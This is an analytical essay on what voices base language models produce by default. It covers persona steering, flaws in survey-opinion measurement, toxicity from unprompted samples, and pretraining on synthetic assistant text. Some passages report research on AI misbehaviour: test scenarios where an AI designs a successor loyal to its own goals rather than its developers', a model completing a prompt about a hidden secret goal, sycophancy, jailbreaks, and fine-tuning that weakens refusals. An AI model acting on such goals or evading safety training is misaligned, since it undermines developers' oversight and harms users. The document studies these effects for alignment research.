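*The Assistant Axis* used five sentence openings to find out how base models describe a speaker. Three are about purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to" and "I exist to"), and two are about traits ("I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am"). The base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B completed each opening 400 times at every experimental setting, with up to 512 tokens per completion.

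Claude Sonnet 4.5 first summarised each completion in a few words. The researchers then chose a small set of labels, and Claude sorted the completions by label. The purpose labels included mental health, coaching, religion, medicine, education, and professional work such as law or sales. For the trait openings, Claude labelled only the first three traits in each completion.

Each model completed three purpose openings 400 times each, and 1,200 completions are enough to estimate a 10% share to within about one percentage point. The paper shows the shares only in a graph, and only for some of the labels that changed during the experiment. It gives no figures for the models' unaltered output, so we can't tell from the text what proportion of base Gemma's speakers were religious, for instance.

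The labelling instructions give some idea of what the models wrote, because the researchers created the labels after seeing the summaries. The examples under the labels include hypnotherapists, life coaches, tarot readers, energy healers, estate agents and dating profiles. The instructions also cover how to classify a "Spiritual Business Coach". Many of these speakers sound like self-employed people describing their services on their websites. The list has no label for an AI system, so a completion in that voice would probably have gone under "other".

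This is roughly what the openings should produce. Few people write "My job is to" in public, and those who do are often trying to attract clients. Counting the completions would therefore exaggerate how often the model writes as such people by default, as it would with the opening "I". "I exist to" is an even stranger phrase and probably favours speakers with a spiritual calling or a mission statement.

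Prompts that begin a description of the speaker's traits have the same problem. "I would describe myself as" is common in job applications and dating profiles, where people seldom begin with their faults. A high share of friendly, hardworking speakers would largely reflect those genres, so it would be weak evidence about the model's character prior.

The prompts that ask for life stories also favour people who agree to an interview and answer at length, so people who would have ignored the question hardly appear. This may be why these prompts give such a different impression of the typical speaker from the other method, which has the model continue the start of a sentence that often belongs to an advertisement.

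### Steering towards the assistant

Researchers used the sentence openings mainly to test what happens when they push a base model towards the assistant character. They first recorded the internal activity of post-trained models, both during ordinary answers and while the models played characters from a list of 275, such as a bard, a ghost or a prophet. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the ordinary answers. This gives a direction inside the network, which the paper calls the Assistant Axis. Adding a multiple of this direction at every token, a technique called steering, makes the network's activity more like an assistant's.

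The researchers took the direction from the post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and added it to the base versions. Both base models then wrote as therapists, consultants and similar professionals more often, and mentioned religious or spiritual purposes much less often. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious or stubborn, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less.

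The paper concludes that the assistant character mainly builds on helpful human types that base models already represent, and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI. The rise in therapists and consultants supports this reading, because a direction taken from a chatbot's activity led a model with no chatbot training to produce helpful human characters.

The fall in religious speakers is harder to interpret because the direction points away from the average of the role-played characters, who included prophets, hermits and other mystical figures. Moving along it would reduce spiritual language even if the assistant character had no particular connection to secular work. Repeating the experiment with different characters, such as plumbers and accountants, would show how much of the fall comes from the choice of characters.

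Steering a base model's activations along a chosen direction shows what the model can write, which may differ from what it usually writes unprompted. A base model that has learned from thousands of therapists' websites can write as a therapist when steered, even if it does so in only one of a thousand unprompted samples. The direction in this experiment also came from post-trained models, so the result depended on how those models represent an assistant.

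The voice that appears when a post-trained model's assistant character weakens is weak evidence of the model's original voice. The paper told three post-trained models to act as professionals, such as economists and debuggers, then steered them away from the assistant. Qwen 3 32B often invented a human life, such as that of an economist from São Paulo. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman characters, and Llama 3.3 70B adopted human and nonhuman characters about equally often. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama shifted to a theatrical, mystical style. These differences suggest that the results depend on the model and the strength of the steering. The prompts had also assigned the models roles, so these voices did not appear without instructions.

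The paper also compares how the base and post-trained versions of Gemma represent characters. The researchers fed the post-trained model's role-played answers to the base model, recorded its activity and looked for the main ways that activity varied between characters. The first three patterns closely matched those in the post-trained model, with similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, where 1 would mean that two patterns had the same direction. In both versions, the first pattern had bohemians and bards near one end and engineers near the other.

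The average activity for each character was even closer, with a similarity above 0.99. That figure may be less impressive than it seems, because averages over thousands of tokens can share a large component unrelated to character. The researchers subtracted the overall average before looking for the main patterns, so the similarities between those patterns are more informative.

This is good evidence that base Gemma distinguishes a bard's answer from an engineer's in much the same way as its post-trained version does. However, the researchers tested only the finished base model, so the comparison can't show when in pretraining the distinction formed. The base model also wrote none of the text, so the results don't show what it writes when given an empty prompt.

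## Opinions and hostility when no speaker is specified

When a survey question doesn't specify whose opinion to give, base models choose among lettered options mostly by the letter, and their answers are close to random once researchers correct for this. Later work attributed to this bias the 2023 results that seemed to show base models have the views of moderate Americans with low incomes. Researchers who used reworded statements instead found a weak lean to the left. Hostility is easier to measure because researchers can sample text from a start token and score it. About one in 60 short samples from GPT-2 contained something toxic.

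### The 2023 survey of model opinions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine models. The questions came from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns to family life. The researchers recorded the probabilities that each model gave to "A", "B" and so on as the next token, left out the option of refusing, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. They then compared the result with the answers of 60 American demographic groups:

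closeness = average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers, and N is the number of options. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that puts all its probability on the second option scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and one that puts it all on the fourth scores 0.

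Four of the models were base models. The table shows two of them, OpenAI's ada and davinci, next to the post-trained text-davinci-003.

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
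| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.698 |

The base models' opinions were closest to those of people who were moderate, poor, and Protestant or Catholic. Santurkar and colleagues suggested this might be because the models had learned from similar pools of internet writers. The opinions of OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to those of liberal, educated, and wealthy people. AI21 Labs' one post-trained model still resembled the base models.

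The gaps between groups are small, about 0.03 for the base models. Oddly, ada (350 million parameters) fits every group in the table better than davinci (175 billion). The education results also conflict with the sampled life stories, in which more than half of the narrators had degrees. Because text-davinci-003 was not built on davinci, the last two columns don't isolate the effect of post-training.

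### Why random answers look moderate

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question at random, with a 50% probability for each answer. One group splits 55 to 45 on the question, and another splits 80 to 20. By the formula above, the model scores 0.95 with the first group and 0.70 with the second, so it appears to share the first group's opinions even though its answers are random.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) that this explains most of the base-model results. They gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey, in the same lettered format. All the models favoured the letter "A", and those with a few billion parameters or fewer did so very strongly. GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with too many men when the options were in their usual order, and reversing the order would give it too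 many women.

The researchers averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options to remove the effect of option order. The base models then gave nearly equal probability to every answer, regardless of model size or question. For example, they gave about even odds that a person had given birth in the past year, though hardly anyone in a census sample has.

The same pattern held for the Pew polls. Moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics gave the most evenly divided answers in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found poorly represented, gave some of the least evenly divided answers. This is strong evidence that the 2023 ranking reflects the groups more than the models.

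Santurkar and colleagues had tested the effect of option order by shuffling the options once for each question, and the ranking of groups hardly changed. But shuffling only spreads a model's preference for "A" over different answers, so it can't show that the answers reflect an underlying view.

Averaging over orders can detect a political lean when the answers contain one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used this method on post-trained models with no assigned persona and found that the larger ones leaned towards the libertarian left. Base models' answers to the lettered questions showed almost no lean.

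Bias can come from the answer words as well as the letters. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that a base version of OLMo answered "no" all 1,222 times in a test with yes-or-no political questions. Shuffling the options would not fix this bias, but asking about the opposite policy would expose it.

Few studies have given personality questionnaires to true base models, and such studies would face the same problem. A model that picks at random on a scale from 1 to 5 averages 3 on every trait, which a researcher could mistake for a balanced personality. A score from a single wording of a questionnaire also looks fragile. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much naming a trait, such as a high tolerance for risk, shifted a model's choice between two answers, before and after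 post-training. They fitted the relationship between the two shifts on one version of the prompt. When they reworded the prompt, that relationship predicted the shifts less well than a newly fitted one in all six pairs of models they tested. Their prompts named the trait, so the study didn't measure a default personality.

### Newer base models

Several later studies report that base models match human answers better than their post-trained versions. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports a similarity to real survey answers of 0.765 for the base version of Llama 3 and 0.613 for the post-trained version, where 1 is a perfect match. *SimBench* (2025) compared 13 pairs of base and post-trained models and found that the base models did better on questions that divided people, while the post-trained models did better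 where people mostly agreed.

*SimBench* takes this as a sign that base models keep the variety of opinion in their training text. But these comparisons can't establish that a base model has learned what people think, because a model answering at random would produce the same pattern. Its evenly spread answers would be nearly right when people are divided and badly wrong when they agree. A post-trained model that puts nearly all its probability on one option does better when people agree than when they are divided.

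Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, ran a test that depends much less on format. They used 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare on at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negation and a version with the opposite meaning, and combined each wording with 12 instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each combination at temperature 1, or 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agreed with everything would often contradict itself, which would pull its score towards zero. Since only two of the six wordings reverse the meaning, a tendency to agree may still affect the score.

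The three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B, mostly favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society, and mostly opposed free-market economics. These leanings were weak. Olmo and Falcon had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policy issues, and Pythia had none on four. Pythia also slightly favoured restricting migration, which the other two opposed. Olmo's post-trained versions leaned in the same directions as its base version, usually more strongly.

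The training text also leans left. In a sample of Olmo 3's main pretraining data, excluding code and mathematics, a classifier labelled 3.8% of documents as left-leaning and 2.2% as right-leaning. Across the eight issues, the stances in this text correlated with the base model's answers at 0.92. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon and 0.66 for Pythia, but Pythia's was not significant.

Each of these correlations is based on eight data points. The training corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's answers would probably match Olmo's training data about as well as Falcon's own. The study therefore supports a link between web text in general and a mild left lean, but it can't show that a particular model's views came from its particular corpus.

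About 94% of the sampled documents took neither side. If unprompted samples even roughly match the training text, most of them will express no political opinion. A survey question makes the model take a stance when it would otherwise write about nonpolitical subjects, such as tents or blood vessels.

In other recent work, too, the political lean is easier to find after post-training. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that measures of political bias often changed with the prompt, but that post-trained models were generally further left. Post-trained models also gave more neutral answers in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a test based on politicians' social media posts. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% for the base version of Gemma-3-12B to 22.1% for the post-trained version, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. A model may tend to skip the neutral option regardless of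 the question, so the lower rates don't show that base models are more opinionated.

Some researchers ask a model to state what percentage of people would choose each option, instead of measuring the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that the stated percentages match the distribution of public opinion better, while the letter probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) finds that, in most conditions, base models' estimates were at least as good as assuming an even split. Base models therefore have some knowledge of public opinion before post-training, but a model with this knowledge does not necessarily write like a typical member of the public.

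Open-ended answers come closer to the text a base model writes by default. *Emulate or Estimate?* also compared such answers across groups. For the base version of Qwen3-14B, the differences between groups ranked in much the same order as among real people (correlation 0.754). But comparing groups requires telling the model which group it is writing as. A test of default opinions would have to sample text without naming a group, keep the passages that express a view, and count them.

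### Hostility from a start token

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) studied toxicity in unprompted text in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They generated 10,000 texts of up to 20 tokens from each of five models, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. GPT-2 and GPT-3 received only the token that separates documents, and GPT-1 received a full stop. The other two models were versions of CTRL, which was trained with a label for each kind of source. One started from a label for web pages and the other from a label for Wikipedia, so both prompts indicated a genre.

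The researchers scored each text with Perspective API, a commercial tool that estimates the probability that a passage is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. Their main measure was expected maximum toxicity:

E[max(t(x₁), t(x₂), …, t(x_k))]

Here x₁ to x_k are k samples, t is the toxicity score, and E is the average over many sets of k samples. The measure is the expected toxicity score of the most toxic text among k samples.

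GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity without a prompt was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. All five models tested passed 0.5 within 100 samples, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. GPT-3 was similar to GPT-2. GPT-1 reached high scores sooner than the others, and the Wikipedia version of CTRL scored clearly lower.

These figures sound alarming partly because they describe the worst sample. If a voice appears in a share p of samples, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent samples is

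1 − (1 − p)^k

The table assumes a model whose text scores 0.95 in 1% of samples and 0.05 in the rest. The chance that at least one of 100 samples scores 0.95 is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Samples | Chance of at least one hostile text | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.06 |
| 25 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.95 |

The model is the same in every row, and 99% of what it writes is harmless. Publishing only the nastiest of a thousand samples will still make it look vicious. The average score or the share of toxic samples is a better measure of a default voice. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) reports average toxicity separately from the expected maximum because the two measure different things.

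The formula can also convert the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 samples into a rate per sample. That chance was 33% for GPT-2, which implies a rate of about 1.6%, and 45% for the next larger GPT-2 model, which implies 2.4%. Hostility was therefore rare in both models, but *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many applications.

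The hostile samples seem to come from different speakers. GPT-1 was trained on novels, and its published examples read like quarrels and love scenes, in which the rude person is a character. Several of GPT-3's examples read like pornographic advertising. One text from the Wikipedia version of CTRL reports a critic's opinion of a television character, and Perspective API gave it a toxicity score of 0.72, probably because of one crude word. The tool also tends to give higher scores to text in African American English and text that mentions minority groups. When the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 samples themselves, they agreed with the tool about 80% of the time.

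### What filtering changes

Unprompted hostility roughly tracked the toxicity of the training text. About 9% of sentences sampled from GPT-1's books were toxic by the same measure, as were 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data. OpenAI had blocked links from some offensive Reddit forums when it collected that data. An open copy of the corpus, made without that blocklist, had a rate of only 2.1%, so blocking whole forums was evidently an imprecise way to filter out toxic text.

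Gehman and colleagues tested the effect of the data directly by training GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, chosen from either the least toxic or the most toxic 2% of the open copy. They also tried banning a list of swear words and slurs during sampling. The last column below shows their results converted to a rate per sample.

| Version of GPT-2 | Expected maximum, 25 samples | Chance of at least one toxic text | Implied rate per sample |
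|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.44 | 33% | 1.6% |
| Banned words | 0.42 | 27% | 1.3% |
| Further training on the least toxic text | 0.30 | 9% | 0.4% |
| Further training on the most toxic text | 0.80 | 93% | 10% |

Further training on clean text cut the rate by about three quarters, while banning words reduced it much less. But when the retrained model was given the first half of a toxic sentence, in 59% of cases it still wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

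Developers now filter pretraining data far more heavily than OpenAI did in 2019, but the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters select for other qualities, so any effect on hostility is incidental. FineWeb-Edu reduces the share of comment sections, where people argue, while DCLM increases it, so the two filters may have opposite effects on hostility. Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering by toxicity score could remove text by African American writers because the scores are biased. Repeating their start-token test on base models trained with each filter would take little compute and would show how hostile those models are compared with GPT-2.

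## How far the AI assistant has become a default voice of base models

When OpenAI trained GPT-3, AI assistants had written almost nothing for it to imitate. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted a great deal of chatbot text online, and developers have begun adding example conversations to pretraining data. Recent base models can write as an AI assistant when the prompt calls for one, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often they do so unprompted.

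### How assistant text gets into pretraining

People paste chatbot conversations into forums and blogs, publish articles that a chatbot drafted, and write news stories and fiction about AI. Each kind of text could affect a base model's voice differently. A pasted conversation includes an assistant as a speaker. An article drafted by a chatbot may have an assistant's register but no evident speaker, and a story about a rogue chatbot describes the character from outside.

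A commenter on *the void* (2025), an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, writes that training corpora since about late 2023 contain "huge amounts" of ChatGPT conversations. The commenter gives no figure, and there seems to be no published one.

The nearest figures for the share of chatbot conversations in training data come from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used a blocklist to find text about AI. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data and 7.9% of the mid-training data. These figures can't be read as the share of chatbot conversations, because the list was meant to catch any discussion of AI, along with unflattering portraits of intelligent nonhumans such as HAL 9000.

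Filtering can also favour an assistant's register. The DCLM filter's reference set is mostly GPT-4 conversations, so the filter may select human-written pages that have a helpful, explanatory tone.

Mid-training adds questions with answers, such as the Flan tasks in Olmo 3's mix, and sometimes whole conversations. Flan tasks train the model to follow a question with an answer, but the answers seldom claim to come from an AI. A base model that answers a question may therefore sound like ChatGPT when it is only continuing the question-and-answer format, as it would with an exam key.

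Developers can also write documents to shape the assistant. Anthropic's researchers have used a separate mid-training phase to train models on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Two experiments from 2026, described below, tested this approach on models trained from scratch.

### How often the assistant turns up

The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page, compares the base and post-trained versions of a small Mistral model on the prompt "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" It explains that the base model has no indication that this is a conversation. But the more conversations a model's training data contains, the more likely the model is to continue with a sympathetic reply.

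The evidence from emptier prompts is mostly anecdotal. In the 2024 survey of the most likely outputs from a start token, none of the six base models' outputs contained a chatbot's greeting or a claim to be an AI, although Llama 3's began with an exercise and its answer. The survey covered only one output per model, so it can't rule out a voice that appears in 5% of samples, and all six models are now old.

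There is much more data on what models call themselves when asked. The online post *who do llms self identify as* describes asking 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" without a system prompt. About 60% of them gave a name other than their official one at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. An earlier post, *some models don't identify with their official name*, says that nearly all the first chatbots after ChatGPT called themselves ChatGPT, and suggests that they had no other evidence of what an AI assistant was like.

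These appear to be post-trained models, so the figures are not rates for base models. The wrong name could also come from post-training, since developers sometimes train one model on another's answers. A question addressed to "you" also already presupposes a speaker who can give a name.

Some base models refuse harmful requests, another habit that people associate with assistants. In one test, base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. A reader of the results pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe utterances out of its pretraining data, which might make a refusal the most likely reply. But Llama 1, whose training text predates ChatGPT, also refused some requests. People turn down harmful requests too, so a refusal is poor evidence that the speaker is an AI.

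Olmo 3's published data mix allows a rough guess at how often the model will produce a conversation with an assistant when given no prompt. Its example conversations come to about 1.1 billion tokens, which is 1.1% of the mid-training data but only about 0.02% of all the training data. About one in 90 unprompted samples should be such a conversation if samples match the mid-training data, or about one in 5,500 if they match all the training data. Both estimates leave out chatbot text from the web and ignore differences in document length.

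Ten thousand samples would be enough to tell which estimate is closer, since the first implies about 110 assistant conversations and the second about two. The experimenter would need to count separately the samples that answer a question, those laid out as a conversation with an assistant, and those whose speaker claims to be an AI. Repeating the count on base models with different data cut-off dates would show whether the assistant voice has become more common.

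### When character traits take shape

*The Assistant Axis* looked for distinctions between characters only in a finished base model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined how early such distinctions appear, using 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, which are copies of the model saved during training.

They chose four traits: evil, sycophantic (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), impolite and humorous. For each trait they described a character who has it and one who has the opposite trait. The evil character, for example, was a man named Alex who "operates with intent to cause harm". The model then continued a hypothetical situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet.

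A second model scored every continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored high enough on both. From the rest they computed a persona vector:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the network's average internal activity at one layer while it writes continuations that show the trait, and h̄⁻ is the same average for continuations that show the opposite. Like the Assistant Axis, v is a direction inside the network. The researchers steered the model along v as it continued new, neutral prompts, and measured how much the trait score rose.

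The method worked within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 12 billion tokens. Before that, the model couldn't write coherently enough for the method to apply, so the distinctions may form even earlier. The evil direction was about as effective at 12 billion tokens as it would ever be, but the humorous one barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

The directions kept changing afterwards, and the earliest usable ones had a similarity of only about 0.3 out of 1 to the final ones. They could still push the fully post-trained Olmo 3 towards the trait. The results were broadly similar for Apertus 8B, which has a different tokenizer and training mix.

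As in other steering experiments, being able to steer a model along a direction does not show that the model often writes that way. At some checkpoints the model seldom expressed a trait even when the prompt described it, yet the direction from those checkpoints steered as strongly as later ones did. The study shows that a base model learns early to distinguish kinds of character, but it does not establish when an AI assistant becomes one of those kinds, since none of the four traits is specific to an AI.

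### Changing how a base model portrays an AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI changes how a base model expects an AI to behave. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The first model had ordinary data. For the second, they removed the documents the blocklist flagged and repeated others to replace them. The other two had the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

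The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The prompts cast the model as an AI assistant, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of the answers and several wordings. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect of the documents would carry over to them. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

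| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the bad action 50% of the time. The 45% and 51% in the first column are close to that, so they could come from models that mostly have no preference, as was the case for base models on lettered survey questions. They are therefore weak evidence that web text gives a base model a hostile picture of AI. A lack of preference can't explain the results in the last row. Documents making up 1% of the data gave the model a strong expectation that an AI would behave well, even in situations the documents did not cover.

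Removing text about AI also lowered the rate, by 14 and 18 points. Tice and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary discussion of AI makes models predict worse behaviour. They may well be right, but they trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

Adding the synthetic documents only in the last 1% of training changed the base model's answers more than spreading ten times as many documents over the whole run. This fits the idea that a base model's defaults follow the data it was trained on last.

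All four models then went through the same post-training, on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of well-behaved AIs. After post-training, even the model trained on examples of badly behaved AIs chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

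Because the prompts introduced an AI, the experiment measured what character the model associates with AIs, not how often it would write about one unprompted. A model could portray every AI as virtuous and still rarely write about one.

### An assistant persona from the first token

Tice and colleagues mostly trained their models on descriptions of AIs, whereas Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added first-person text from an assistant throughout pretraining. Another model wrote this text as reflections on ordinary training documents, in the voice of somebody who holds the values listed in a written constitution. Each reflection averages 53 tokens and appears at a random point in the document, after a special marker that signals the change of speaker.

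The researchers added reflections to about 51 million documents, roughly a tenth of the total. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless, so that the persona wouldn't appear only alongside harmful text. The reflections made up about 0.55% of the training tokens.

The researchers trained the model to predict the text of the reflections but left the marker itself out of the loss. The model therefore learned what to write after the marker but not to write the marker, so it should almost never begin a reflection unprompted. The method prepares this persona's voice for later use in post-training and was never designed to make it common in base-model samples.

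The main comparison used five models, each with 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One had reflections in its training data from the start, and another had the same reflections only in mid-training. The researchers arranged the data so that both learned from exactly the same tokens. A third model had reflections in both phases. The other two were controls, one trained on ordinary data and one for which the researchers excluded harmful documents from the loss. All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations rewritten to suit the persona.

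Minder and colleagues report their main scores for the models after this post-training, so the scores are only indirect evidence about the base models. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model with early reflections chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the one with late reflections. At a smaller scale, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. Models with early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity. But late reflections worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

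The speaker in the reflections seems to matter as well as the content. On a test of the constitution, the smaller models with third-person reflections scored close to a model with no reflections.

The researchers tested whether the assistant drew on the pretraining persona or learned everything from the rewritten conversations. They took one article of the constitution at a time and removed from the post-training data every conversation that cited it. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without reflections never did. Some of what the assistant wrote must therefore have come from pretraining.

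This depended on what Minder and colleagues call persona binding, in which post-training attaches the assistant to a persona already in the network. When they post-trained on the original answers to the same prompts instead of the rewritten ones, the early model lost its particular advantage on the dilemmas. Changing the marker made little difference. So a persona already in the network may not appear if the post-training examples don't resemble it.

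Further training weakened the refusals more than the values. Training on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Scores for values also fell, but the models with early reflections still scored higher than the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored both the refusals and the scores for values.

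The two experiments' results on timing seem to conflict. In Tice and colleagues' tests, adding documents late was nearly as good as adding them throughout: after post-training, the models made bad choices 15.2% of the time with late documents and 13.2% with documents throughout. In Minder and colleagues' dilemmas, adding reflections late had no effect. The most likely reason is that Tice and colleagues' documents covered the same situations as their test questions, whereas the dilemmas required the model to extend its values to new cases. Model size, the form of the text and the post-training also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

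### An unfinished character or one of many

Nostalgebraist's essay starts from the period before any of this data existed. Developers first made assistants by giving a base model a dialogue between a person and a helpful AI that did not yet exist, and later by training it on such dialogues. They specified a few of the assistant's traits, mainly that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, and left the rest of its character undefined, so the model filled it in with whatever its training text suggested. According to jan's summary of the argument in *jan's shortform*, the character became fuller only as writing about real assistants entered later training data.

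If this account is right, base models trained on data from before ChatGPT should write an unstable character when a prompt labels a speaker as an AI assistant, borrowing from science fiction and perhaps customer service. Models with later data should write a character much more like an existing chatbot, and might use that chatbot's name. Without the label, the older models should hardly ever produce an assistant character.

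Some older results are consistent with the idea that the "Assistant" label alone does little to determine which character a base model produces. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist recalls that a 2022 Anthropic paper labelled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant" and found that Anthropic's larger base models tended to agree with the user's stated views. When nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models, they did not show this tendency. The same label apparently produced different characters in different models, though the models also differed in size and training data, which may explain the result.

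The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in 2026, puts more weight on what pretraining has already supplied. On this account, a base model learns to write as a great many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one of them. Marks and colleagues describe this as roughly a Bayesian update:

p(a | D) ∝ p(a) × p(D | a)

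Here a is a possible version of the assistant, D is the set of post-training examples, and p(a) is the weight pretraining gave to that version. Each example favours the versions that would have answered that way.

The assistant persona can start with a tiny weight in the base model. Each training example multiplies its odds, as each token of a prompt does, so six examples that each favour a patient, honest assistant ten to one would raise it from one in a million to even odds. Real training isn't exact Bayesian updating, but this is why the persona selection model can hold even if base models rarely write as assistants. It predicts that the later assistant's traits will exist somewhere in the base model's range, probably in human speakers such as consultants and therapists. This agrees with what happened when researchers steered base models towards the assistant.

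The two accounts are compatible, and Anthropic names nostalgebraist among the people who had discussed these ideas before. In reading samples, *The void* emphasises how the AI character changes as chatbots become more common in the training data, while the persona selection model emphasises the whole range of speakers, including those who never mention AI.

One anecdote is consistent with both. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover. They think it very unlikely that post-training taught this. The model more plausibly took the detail from what people had written about AIs. However, a post-trained model given half a sentence about a secret goal is very different from a base model given an empty prompt.

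In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, evhub doubts that such influences matter much in the end. By evhub's estimate, more discussion of misaligned AI might shift the balance between a good and a bad persona by a couple of bits, a factor of about four, while post-training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure. Jan adds that post-training is no longer short compared with pretraining, and that enough reinforcement learning creates new mechanisms in the network instead of only selecting from existing ones.

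The missing articles in Minder and colleagues' experiment and the 25-point gap in Tice and colleagues' show that the effects of pretraining can persist through ordinary post-training. Neither experiment included the long reinforcement learning that developers now use, so neither resolves evhub's objection for the largest models.

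## How widely the voices are spread, before and after post-training

Studies that compare a base model with its post-trained version nearly always find more variety in the base model's output. The measured size of the difference depends on what the researchers count, and most have counted topics, answers or metaphors rather than speakers.

### Measuring the spread

Suppose a researcher sorts a model's samples by voice and finds three voices, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Entropy turns these shares into one number:

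H = −Σ_i p_i × ln(p_i)

Here p_i is the share of voice i. H is zero if every sample has the same voice and highest when all the voices are equally common. In this example H is 1.03, which is hard to interpret, so researchers often report exp(H), the effective number of voices. This is the number of equally common voices that would have the same entropy. In this example it is 2.8, a little below three because the shares are unequal.

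Distributions with very different shapes can have the same effective number. Two voices with 50% each have an effective number of 2. So does a mix in which one voice has 85% and six others have 2.5% each, although the second mix would seem far more monotonous to a reader. Reporting the largest share as well shows the difference.

Two models can also have the same effective number but favour different voices. If a second model has the same three voices with shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, its effective number is again 2.8. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two models are:

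JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

P and Q are the two sets of shares, and M is their average. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for models with no voice in common. For these two models it is about 0.10.

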